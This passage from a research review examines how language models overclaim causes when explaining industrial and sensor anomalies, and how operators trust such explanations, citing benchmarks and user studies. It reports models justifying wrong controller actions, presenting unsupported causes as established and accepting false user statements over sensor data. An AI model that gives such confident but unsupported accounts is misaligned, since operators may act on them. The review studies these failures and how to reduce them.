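| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.170 → 0.148 | 0.155 → 0.127 | 0.137 → 0.128 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 0.214 → 0.080 | 0.207 → 0.080 | 0.200 → 0.082 |
| Least to most evidence, open prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.123 → 0.016 | 0.131 → 0.016 |
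| | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.175 → 0.159 | 0.177 → 0.144 | 0.169 → 0.090 |
| | GPT-5-nano | 0.211 → 0.223 | 0.193 → 0.215 | 0.194 → 0.200 |

The bounded prompt cut GPT-5-nano's score by about 60% in every dataset, but Qwen's by only 6% to 18%. Part of the improvement is automatic, because the prompt tells the models to do things the judge checks for, such as hedging and mentioning missing data. However, scores fell more consistently for unsupported causes and diagnoses than for overconfident wording, so the models did more than add hedges.

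GPT-5-nano's overclaiming score rose slightly in all three datasets when the model was given more evidence. The score should have fallen, because the judge saw the same evidence and could have counted more of the model's claims as supported. But extra context can suggest causes without establishing them. For example, a deadline in a student's calendar makes stress a plausible cause of a bad night, but it doesn't show that the student was stressed. In GLOBEM, the average score across the models fell as evidence was added, but about 90% of that fall came from Llama. A model of that size may have stopped offering causes when it received a long list of readings, which would lower the score even if its judgment hadn't improved.

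These results are a reason for caution about IBM's Condition Insight Agent, which seemed to make far fewer unsupported claims once the model received structured evidence.

Two authors checked the scoring by answering the same questions for 100 explanations. They agreed on whether an explanation contained any overreach in 75.0% of cases and on individual questions in 86.3%, and their total scores had a correlation of 0.817. If each author flagged about 12% of the questions, as the judge did overall, they would agree on 79% by chance, so the 86.3% would correspond to a kappa of only about 0.35. The figures also don't measure how well either author agreed with the judge. The differences between prompts are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores.

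The task resembles explaining an alarm, because in both cases a reading departs from its baseline and the record may not contain the reason. But the rates shouldn't be applied to machines, because engineers understand a pump's mechanisms much better than anyone understands a student's mood, and they can open the pump to check. The threshold for an unusual day was also low, at one standard deviation below the student's baseline. If the data followed a bell curve, about one day in six would qualify, so many of these days may have been ordinary variation.

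### Explaining an action that was wrong

The open prompt asks for a cause but doesn't suggest one. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested a more leading request in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*. Their automatic controller tracked German electricity demand and raised, lowered or held generation each hour. Three language models explained its actions, including 20 per model that were wrong by two criteria: the controller moved generation in the opposite direction to the next change in demand, and its own planner had rated a move in the other direction as better.

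| Model | Wrong actions it justified | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Gemini (version not given) | 19 of 20 | 76% to 99% |

The intervals overlap too much to rank the models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus date from 2024, so current models may do much better or fail in other ways.

In one case, observed demand was 49,840 megawatts, the forecast for the next hour was 50,210, and the controller lowered generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the controller was "anticipating a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". But the forecast in its prompt was higher than observed demand, and the prompt didn't include current generation. Raval and colleagues write that the failed explanations got the direction of the forecast right, but this one apparently didn't.

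Raval and colleagues treat their rates as upper bounds because their prompt encouraged this kind of answer. They asked for one concise sentence on why the controller chose the action and told the model to focus on practical implications, "not the math". They didn't try a neutral question, such as whether the action was consistent with the observed state, so they can't separate the effect of the wording from a general tendency to justify. They also have no record of how they chose the 20 cases, and they wrote down the exact definition of a wrong action only after running the experiment.

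Counting every justification as a failure has another problem. The models could see the forecast but not the next hour's actual demand or the planner's ratings. If the forecast was wrong and the controller followed it, "the controller followed the forecast" would be a fair explanation of a bad action. A better test would count a justification as a failure only when the evidence supplied to the model contradicted the action.

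*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) varied the wording more systematically, though with general factual claims instead of telemetry. Its questions assumed false claims with varying degrees of strength. At the strongest level, reasoning models failed to challenge between 37% and 70% of the false claims. In a sample of failures, the model's reasoning expressed some uncertainty in 57% of cases, and about 12% of cases involved invented evidence.

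A false statement in the evidence can have a similar effect. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave models motion-sensor data from one activity, such as walking, and a user's statement that they were doing another, such as sitting at a desk. Four models with 4 to 35 billion parameters accepted the user's statement in 88.8% to 100% of these conflicts. They did so less often when the sensor data was easier to interpret, which suggests that they relied on the statement partly because they couldn't use the data. The same risk arises if a technician writes in a maintenance log that a valve is fine but the pressure readings indicate otherwise.

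### When the evidence leaves out the cause

The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant from 1993, is a standard test for fault diagnosis. It has 41 measured variables and 12 that the control system can adjust. In an early experiment with language models, *FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024) used a statistical detector to find faults and select the six variables that contributed most to each alarm. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, then proposed three root causes based on the changes in these variables and a description of the plant.

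The detector caught 11 of the 15 faults. When the prompt included a list of all 15 causes, GPT-4o's three choices included an acceptable cause for 7 of the 11 faults, and o1-preview's three choices did so for 9. Without the list, each model proposed a correct or related cause for 8.

The scoring was generous, because the models had three attempts and Khan and colleagues treated some faults as equivalent. Picking three causes from the list at random would succeed for about 4 of the 11 faults. If we count only each model's first listed cause, GPT-4o was right about 4 faults and o1-preview about 5.

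The most informative cases are those in which the six variables didn't reveal the root cause. In Fault 10, the temperature of a feed stream varied at random, but none of the selected variables was directly related to it. They showed that the feed of component A rose 44%, the feed of component E fell slightly, and the stripper, a unit that removes unreacted material from the product, used more steam and ran hotter.

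GPT-4o gave a loss of feed A as the cause, although that feed had risen, and its answer included the caveat that this explained only five of the six changes. o1-preview gave the cause as a gradual slowing of the reaction, perhaps from a worn-out catalyst, and linked all six changes to it. Khan and colleagues found this second explanation plausible and systematic, although it was wrong.

In Fault 13, the actual cause was a drift in the reaction rate. When o1-preview was not given the list of causes, its explanation named a shortage of component D and again accounted for all six changes. GPT-4o's explanation also named a shortage of D, but accounted for only four.

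On these two faults, better reasoning made the wrong explanation more convincing. Accounting for every symptom is weak evidence for a cause when other causes could produce the same symptoms, and neither model had the readings to tell the possible causes apart. The request for three causes also left the models little room to say that the six variables weren't enough to identify the cause. Because the experiment covered only 11 faults and two old models, it is mainly useful for showing how this failure happens rather than estimating how often.

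### Misreading signals and overclaiming

A model can also give a wrong cause because it has misread the data. *FactoryBench* (2026) tests this with recordings from industrial robots, some with deliberately introduced faults. Its questions cover the robot's current state, the effects of events, counterfactuals, and decisions about what is wrong and how to fix it.

The six models tested had trouble even reading the signals. On questions about the robot's state, four of them, including GPT-5.1, scored below a baseline that used a straight-line fit or random guessing. A robotics expert with software tools, but no language model, answered a sample of 60 questions from the first three groups. On the state questions in that sample, the expert scored 0.962 and the best model 0.712. The recordings therefore contained information that the models failed to extract.

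Other results look more like overclaiming. GPT-5.1 recognised only 14% of normal episodes as normal. When a robot had one wrong setting, such as a payload mass of zero, GPT-5.1 typically listed 8 to 12 general suggestions for tuning the robot's motion. It gave a fully correct answer once in 143 attempts and earned half marks in another 67, usually because the right setting appeared somewhere in the list. The benchmark gives this partial credit even if most of the list is irrelevant.

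The researchers also examined the internal activations of one open-weight model. A simple classifier could detect from these activations whether a fault was present, even in tests where the model's answers were worse than chance. The type of fault was much harder to recover. A model may therefore contain information about whether something is wrong without using it in its answer, but this doesn't mean it could have named the cause.

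*Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, October 2026) removes much of the difficulty of reading sensor data by using a simulated espresso machine that provides eight informative readings instead of long series. An agent proposes one of nine faults. If the agent is wrong, it chooses a test and another reading before trying again.

Even with readable evidence, only one of 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the fault on the first attempt more than 60% of the time. It succeeded in 61.1% of runs, compared with 56.8% each for Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The percentages are consistent with 95 runs per model, which would make the gap only four runs. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude Sonnet 5 took an average of 2.26 attempts to find the fault, compared with 1.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

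McCabe and colleagues then repeated the test and asked the agents to explain their diagnoses. GPT-4.1 rated the soundness of each explanation from 0 to 100 without knowing the real fault. Explanations of correct diagnoses averaged 87, while explanations of wrong diagnoses averaged between about 64 and 75, depending on how many attempts remained before the agent succeeded. If one correct and one wrong diagnosis were picked at random, the judge would rate the correct one's explanation higher about 82% of the time. These ratings are useful for deciding which explanations to check, but an explanation of a wrong diagnosis can still look fairly sound.

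Repeated answers showed the models' uncertainty more clearly. When a model gave widely varying diagnoses for the same initial readings, it needed 4.85 attempts on average, compared with 2.46 when its answers were consistent. A monitoring system could collect several diagnoses and warn the operator if they differ.

The espresso test can't directly measure overclaiming, because the agent has to name a fault on every turn, however weak the evidence. A technician might also propose a fault to test it. A proposed fault is an overclaim only if the agent presents it as established.

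### Models released since mid-2026

Newer models may have overcome the failures described so far. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested seven models in October 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. One of the five datasets was again the Tennessee Eastman process, this time with 150 runs, six possible diagnoses, and a numerical summary with definitions of the faults.

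Each model diagnosed every run twice from the same prompt so Kim could measure how often its answer changed by chance. The model then received the diagnosis of a statistical classifier trained on other runs and answered again.

| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
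| Perfect choice between the first and third sources | 92.76% |

The specialist's diagnosis helped the models, but an operator would have done better to use the specialist alone. In 295 of the 1,050 cases, the model was wrong and the specialist was right, and the model failed to correct its answer in 140 of them. In 99 cases, the model was right and the specialist was wrong, and the model adopted the wrong diagnosis in only 15. On this plant, failing to accept correct diagnoses was therefore a larger problem than adopting wrong ones. The prompt may have contributed, because it described the specialist's diagnosis as a prior and not as physical evidence.

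Conflicting advice overturned some correct diagnoses in all five datasets. On one set of bearing recordings, the models resisted wrong advice better when Kim gave them evidence designed for the faults being diagnosed. More reasoning effort did not clearly solve the problem for the chemical plant.

Kim's experiment shows that recent models still misdiagnose simulated faults, but it doesn't measure how they word their explanations. Each answer had to be one diagnosis from a fixed list, with no option for insufficient evidence. A model that would have written "probably a cooling fault, but I can't exclude a change in the feed" got the same mark as one that was certain.

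### Why models overclaim

Missing evidence gives models an opportunity to overclaim. In Fault 10, neither model had a variable that directly indicated the feed temperature. But missing evidence doesn't explain why a model names a cause instead of reporting the gap, and GPT-5-nano overclaimed about as much when it had more data. More evidence should help when it distinguishes between the competing causes, as a second sensor did for Klymenko's detectors, but other data may only suggest more causes.

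Among the influences on overclaiming, the wording of the request has the best experimental support. With the same model and data, the bounded prompt removed more than half of GPT-5-nano's overreach. The prompt worked much less well with Qwen, and it changed several instructions at once, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. An explanation system should at least avoid asking why an action was right, or why a given part failed, before anyone has established that the action was right or that the part failed. The diagnostic questions in IndustryAssetEQA had this problem because they contained the answer.

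Models probably fill many of the gaps with textbook knowledge. o1-preview's story about a slowing reaction was reasonable chemical engineering, and GPT-5.1's tuning tips would suit many robots. The models in *DiagnosticIQ* that kept recommending the usual repair after researchers reversed a rule's conditions may have relied on similar knowledge. But the same knowledge also makes correct diagnosis possible. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) asked agents which property of a simulated mechanical system had changed, if any, and the agents did substantially better when given a description of the system. To isolate the effect of this knowledge on overclaiming, researchers could give a model the same readings with and without the sensors' real names and count the unsupported causes it gives in each case.

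Training may explain why models guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. A model trained to do well on such tests therefore learns to guess even when *p* is tiny.

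Kalai and colleagues also prove that some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. Under their assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The normal pressure of a particular pump is a similar fact, since it can't be inferred from a general pattern and may not appear in the training text.

The experiments on machines fit the argument about tests, since several of them also reward guessing. *FaultExplainer* accepts any of three causes, *FactoryBench* gives half marks for a long list, and Kim's models had to choose a diagnosis. But the support is indirect, because none of these experiments changed how a model was trained. GPT-5-nano's response to the bounded prompt suggests that some overclaiming is a default that instructions can change, rather than an inability to recognise the limits of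 the data.

A penalty for wrong answers would change the incentive. If a wrong diagnosis costs *c* points and "undetermined" scores zero, guessing pays only when:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *c* > 0, or *p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

With a penalty of 9 points, a model should name a fault only if it is more than 90% likely to be right. The test would also need cases in which "undetermined" is the correct answer, which Bendinelli and colleagues filtered out of their benchmark. For example, once a dropped ball has come to rest, its contact force depends only on its mass times gravity, so no one can tell from the readings which of the two has changed. Researchers could put these cases back and count how often a model names a specific fault anyway.

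## What user studies show about trust and reliance

Reducing overclaims makes a plant safer only if operators act differently as a result. Designers usually assume that operators will judge better which explanations to trust and will then make safer decisions, but either step could fail. Operators may not notice that the explanations have improved, or may trust them more without getting better at rejecting the wrong ones. User studies have mostly tested the two steps separately, and mostly with people who don't run plants.

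### Trust, confidence and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Confidence is how sure people are of their own decision, and they typically rate it after deciding. Reliance is whether people follow the system's advice. It is appropriate when they follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice, so researchers can measure appropriate reliance only in experiments where they know the correct answers.

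Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. They conclude that trust ratings are a poor substitute, partly because people can put high trust in a system that merely agrees with them. In 20 of the experiments, people made a decision, saw the advice and then decided again. The informative cases are those in which the first decision and the advice disagree and one of them is right:

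| First diagnosis | Advice | Final diagnosis | Name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance |

Two measures follow from these counts:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance ÷ (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

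relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Suppose three operators each diagnose 100 alarms. For each operator, the first diagnosis and the advice are both right in 55 cases and both wrong in 5. Only the advice is right in 30 cases, and only the first diagnosis is right in 10.

| Operator | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
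| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always follows the advice | 1.00 | 0.00 | 85% |
| Never follows it | 0.00 | 1.00 | 65% |
| Switches in 24 of the 30 cases and holds firm in 8 of the 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 87% |

Operators who follow all the advice have nearly the same final accuracy as operators who can tell good advice from bad. The difference between them would become obvious if the advice got worse.

These measures leave out the five cases in which both are wrong, which could be the most dangerous ones in a plant. If a drifting thermometer leads the operator to believe wrongly that the process has changed, and the explanation contains the same error, there is no disagreement to measure. The measures also treat advice as either right or wrong, but an explanation can name the right fault and still overclaim about the cause. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that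 scores the advice and its explanation separately, which would suit explanations of machines better.

Asking participants for a first decision may also change their behaviour. Someone who has already made a diagnosis can compare it with the advice, but an operator in a control room may read the explanation first. The experiments could therefore understate how readily operators accept a wrong explanation.

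Some studies measure both stated trust and behavior. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of warnings about cyberattacks on drones, combines a trust questionnaire with a log of operators' decisions before and after they used the system. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) compares over-reliance and under-reliance at different levels of stated trust. It warns that people with generally low trust contribute more of the low-trust cases, so a difference in reliance between high and low trust may partly reflect differences between people.

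### Confidence without better judgment

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations that score well for quality help their readers. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, wrote explanations of a statistical model's forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then served as the readers, standing in for people without technical training. Every reader also received the data behind the forecast, including how much each input had contributed to it.

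Across 60 weeks and five experiments, the readers made 2,730 judgments. The table leaves out conditions with less data.

| Task | Right without explanation | Right with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task in another experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how changing an input alters the forecast | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
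| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide enough to include a useful benefit. In the second row's experiment, average confidence rose from 3.81 to 3.95 out of 5 with the explanation, and to 3.90 with an explanation from a different week. This suggests that the presence of text mattered more than its content, but both rises are small, and the one for mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

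The result in the last row is the most worrying. Lukassen and colleagues made forecasts unreliable by falsifying the recent consumption figures, so that winter weeks looked low and summer weeks high. The explanations accurately described how the model had used the false figures. They could therefore have passed an entailment check against those figures, so reducing overclaims would not have prevented this failure.

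The explanations seem to have made the readers less willing to flag any forecast, but no worse at telling reliable forecasts from unreliable ones. Without explanations, the odds of flagging an unreliable forecast were about 8 times the odds of flagging a reliable one. With explanations, they were about 10 times. The reluctance to flag is still a problem in a plant, where missing a bad reading usually does more harm than checking a good one. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the explanation, and acknowledge that they need to repeat the tests with people.

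### Whether people can spot wrong answers

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a $0.25 bonus for each correct judgment.

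The study had five groups of 25 people. One saw only the answer. The others also saw the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments on both sides. Palod and colleagues define false trust as:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
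| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues write that reasoning and one-sided arguments significantly increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but their figures show that false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. In a footnote, they attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. Full reasoning made people accept more right answers and did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points.

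Two-sided arguments had the best result for wrong answers, a 7.3-point reduction in acceptance, but the evidence is weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even if every judgment is treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about −7 to 21 points. The increase in right answers accepted with full reasoning is better supported, with an interval of roughly 2 to 27 points. The paper reports no significance tests.

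Participants' opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful the explanations were. They found the one-sided argument helpful in 83.0% of cases and the full reasoning in only 56.5%. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. A plant that asks its operators whether explanations are helpful could therefore choose the more persuasive system.

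Another weakness of the false trust score is that it depends on how often the AI is wrong, which was half the time in this study. If only 2% of answers were wrong, and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the group with two-sided arguments, false trust would fall from 40.9% to about 1.4%. They would still accept nearly half of the wrong answers. For a plant, the share of wrong explanations that operators accept is a more useful measure.

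### Citations, code and red marks

Readers might do better when they can see the evidence than when they see only an argument. Law, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, using claims about visitors to an online shop, such as the share of sessions that came from email. The participants had jobs involving data analysis. One group saw each claim with a citation that opened a panel showing the steps and results behind the number. Another saw the Python code and its output, and a third saw only the claims.

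Two experiments each had 90 people in groups of 30. All ten claims were right in the first experiment, and four were wrong in the second. People rated each claim's accuracy, and afterwards the chatbot's overall reliability, on a scale from −3 to 3.

| Average rating | Citations | Code | No explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right claims, first experiment | 2.55 | 2.44 | 0.93 |
| Right claims, second experiment | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
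| Wrong claims, second experiment | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |
| Chatbot's reliability, second experiment | 0.77 | 1.80 | 1.37 |

For the citation group only, the interface marked wrong claims in red, along with the conflicting step in the panel. That group's strong result on wrong claims therefore shows that people believe a red mark, but not that they can find errors by reading citations. The code group is a better test of unaided checking. On average, its members were neutral about the wrong claims, which was significantly better than the group without explanations but not good enough to rely on.

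A checking program can mark only the errors it finds, and every check described so far misses some. Law and colleagues' interface shows passing claims in blue, so a missed error would appear in blue, with a citation. Operators might accept it more readily than an unmarked claim. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment and including some errors that the checker had missed.

The last row shows why a high trust rating is the wrong target. The citation group was the best at telling right claims from wrong ones, yet it gave the chatbot the lowest reliability rating, significantly below the code group's. One participant wrote that inconsistent calculations made the analysis unreliable, which was sensible because the chatbot got four claims out of ten wrong. Law and colleagues caution that they measured perceived accuracy, not whether participants made better decisions.

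In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust something, with and without a language model's explanations. With explanations, their accuracy rose by 28.97% and their confidence by 24.73%. These averages don't separate out the cases where an explanation was wrong, which is when a rise in confidence is harmful.

### Engineers reading verification results at Bosch

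Engineers might be harder to mislead than online volunteers. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*, Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) studied 13 engineers at Bosch, the German car-parts manufacturer, who had to work out why a design had failed a model checker's test. A model checker reports a failure as a counterexample, a hard-to-read sequence of states that leads to the violation.

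Each engineer first received the checker's raw output for a simple airbag system and then, within fifteen days, an explanation for a more complex power-steering system. The explanation came from a program, not a language model. It named the conflicting requirements and components in near-ordinary English, highlighted the faulty state and gave the value the checker had expected there.

| Result, out of 13 engineers | Raw output | Explanation |
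| --- | --- | --- |
| Found the output easy to understand | 6 | 12 |
| Identified both faulty components | 8 | 10 |
| Identified all the faulty specifications | 4 | 9 |
| Gave the right reason for the fault | 4 | 11 |
| Proposed a right fix | 4 | 9 |
| Felt more confident in their understanding | 6 | 13 |

This study is more useful than a satisfaction survey because the engineers had to solve a problem. But there was no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The engineers also knew the researchers had developed the explanation method, which may have made their opinions more favourable. Two choices biased the results against the method: the second system was harder, and the researchers had highlighted the faulty specifications in the raw output, which the checker doesn't normally do.

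With 13 people, chance is also hard to rule out. Five more people identified all the faulty specifications the second time, but an exact test would give p = 0.06 even if nobody did worse. The increase of seven in the number who gave the right reason is stronger evidence, with p = 0.02 in the same best case.

The explanations raised the engineers' confidence more than their performance. All 13 agreed that the explanation made them confident in their understanding, but four hadn't identified all the faulty specifications. Every explanation in the study was correct, so the study measured comprehension rather than appropriate reliance, which includes rejecting bad explanations. Only four engineers said they would probably or definitely want the tool in their own projects. The others were less interested mostly because it didn't fit their existing tools and processes.

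### From better information to safer plants

Even an operator with well-placed trust may not make better decisions. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 industrial decision-makers, recruited online, either a language-model chatbot or a conventional dashboard, both with access to the same manufacturing data. The participants completed three tasks of increasing complexity.

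Average accuracy was 0.756 with the chatbot and 0.730 with the dashboard, a difference that could be chance (95% interval −0.012 to 0.064). The chatbot group scored higher on the easiest task (0.933 against 0.857) and lower on the hardest (0.470 against 0.502). Yet the chatbot group found even the hardest task less demanding than the dashboard group did. A tool can make a difficult decision feel easier without making it more accurate, and people may then stop looking for help too early.

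Figliè and colleagues also asked participants how likely they were to act "based solely on the information" from their assigned tool. The chatbot had no advantage, so participants didn't appear to trust it blindly. But the question measured stated intention, and the researchers did not record whether people accepted specific pieces of wrong advice.

A plant simulator can also measure what happens to the plant. In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), 92 people, mainly master's students in chemical engineering, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23. The first had a basic alarm system, the second had a system that filtered out less important alarms, the third had filtered alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus AI support.

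Each person dealt with three failures. In the hardest, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms, and the operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field made the repair. The simulator recorded how quickly people reacted, how accurately they adjusted the controls and how the episode ended. Outcomes ranged from a safe plant to a shutdown to an overheated reactor or, in the other two failures, an imploded tank. These measures reflect safety much more directly than a trust rating does.

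This design can show whether the AI support as a whole makes a difference, but it can't isolate the effect of the explanation if the support also includes instructions. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a panel in a similar simulator that shows a shortened procedure together with the root cause of a predicted failure, even before the alarm. An operator could follow the procedure without reading the cause. To test overclaims, researchers could give all operators the same procedure but show some a supported cause, some an overclaimed cause and some no cause. They could then count how many operators notice the overclaim and record how each episode ends.

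### A model of what a lower rate could mean

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the steps combine. It is a model, not a finding. Suppose a plant's software writes 200 explanations a week. At the expert panel's rates for IndustryAssetEQA, 2% would mean 4 severe overclaims a week and 28% would mean 56. The number that get past the operators is:

missed overclaims = explanations × overclaim rate × (1 − share caught)

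| Overclaim rate | Severe overclaims a week | Share caught | Missed a week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28% | 56 | 50% | 28 |
| 28% | 56 | 95% | 2.8 |
| 2% | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| 2% | 4 | 25% | 3 |
| 2% | 4 | 0% | 4 |

If operators catch half of the overclaims at either rate, the better system reduces the number missed from 28 to 2. But they may catch a smaller share when overclaims are rare. Suppose four operators each read 50 explanations a week. At 28%, each sees 14 severe overclaims a week and soon learns to check. At 2%, each sees only one and may stop looking after a few weeks. Amazu and colleagues describe a related danger in highly automated plants, where operators who have had little to do suddenly become essential when the automation fails.

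Lower vigilance alone is unlikely to cancel the whole improvement. Even if operators caught none of the 4 remaining overclaims, they would miss more than before only if they had previously caught more than 52 of the 56, or 93%. These 4 may be harder to spot, however, because a system's own checks tend to remove the obvious ones.

A missed overclaim does damage only if somebody acts on it. Suppose operators using the worse system catch half of its overclaims, missing 28 a week, and double-check most of their actions, so that 5% of the missed ones lead to a wrong action. They would take 1.4 wrong actions a week (28 × 0.05). Suppose operators using the better system catch only a quarter of its overclaims, missing 3 a week, and act wrongly on half of those because they now trust the system. They would take 1.5 wrong actions a week (3 × 0.50). The plant would be no safer, even though the better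 system makes one-fourteenth as many overclaims. For this to happen, the share of missed overclaims that lead to wrong actions has to rise tenfold, which may be unrealistic, but a plant can't rule it out by measuring the text alone.

Distrust can also lead operators to dismiss useful explanations. Each week, the worse system writes 144 explanations that aren't severe overclaims, and the better one writes 196. If operators wrongly dismiss 30% of these from the worse system and 5% from the better one, they lose about 43 useful explanations from the first and 10 from the second. Counting only missed overclaims would therefore understate the benefit of the better system.

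Some design choices might keep operators checking the AI's advice. In Raees and Papangelis's review, people relied on advice more appropriately when the interface made them think before accepting it, or when they could get a second opinion. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect. Each of these results rests on one or a few experiments, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review used people without relevant expertise. Asking operators for their own diagnosis before showing the AI's is also much easier with one alarm than during a flood of them.

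Researchers could use a simulator to test directly whether operators miss a larger share of overclaims when overclaims are rare. Two groups of operators would see the same 20 overclaims, one group among about 70 explanations (28%) and the other among 1,000 (2%). If the second group caught a much smaller share, a plant that adopted a system with fewer overclaims would also need a way to keep its operators alert.
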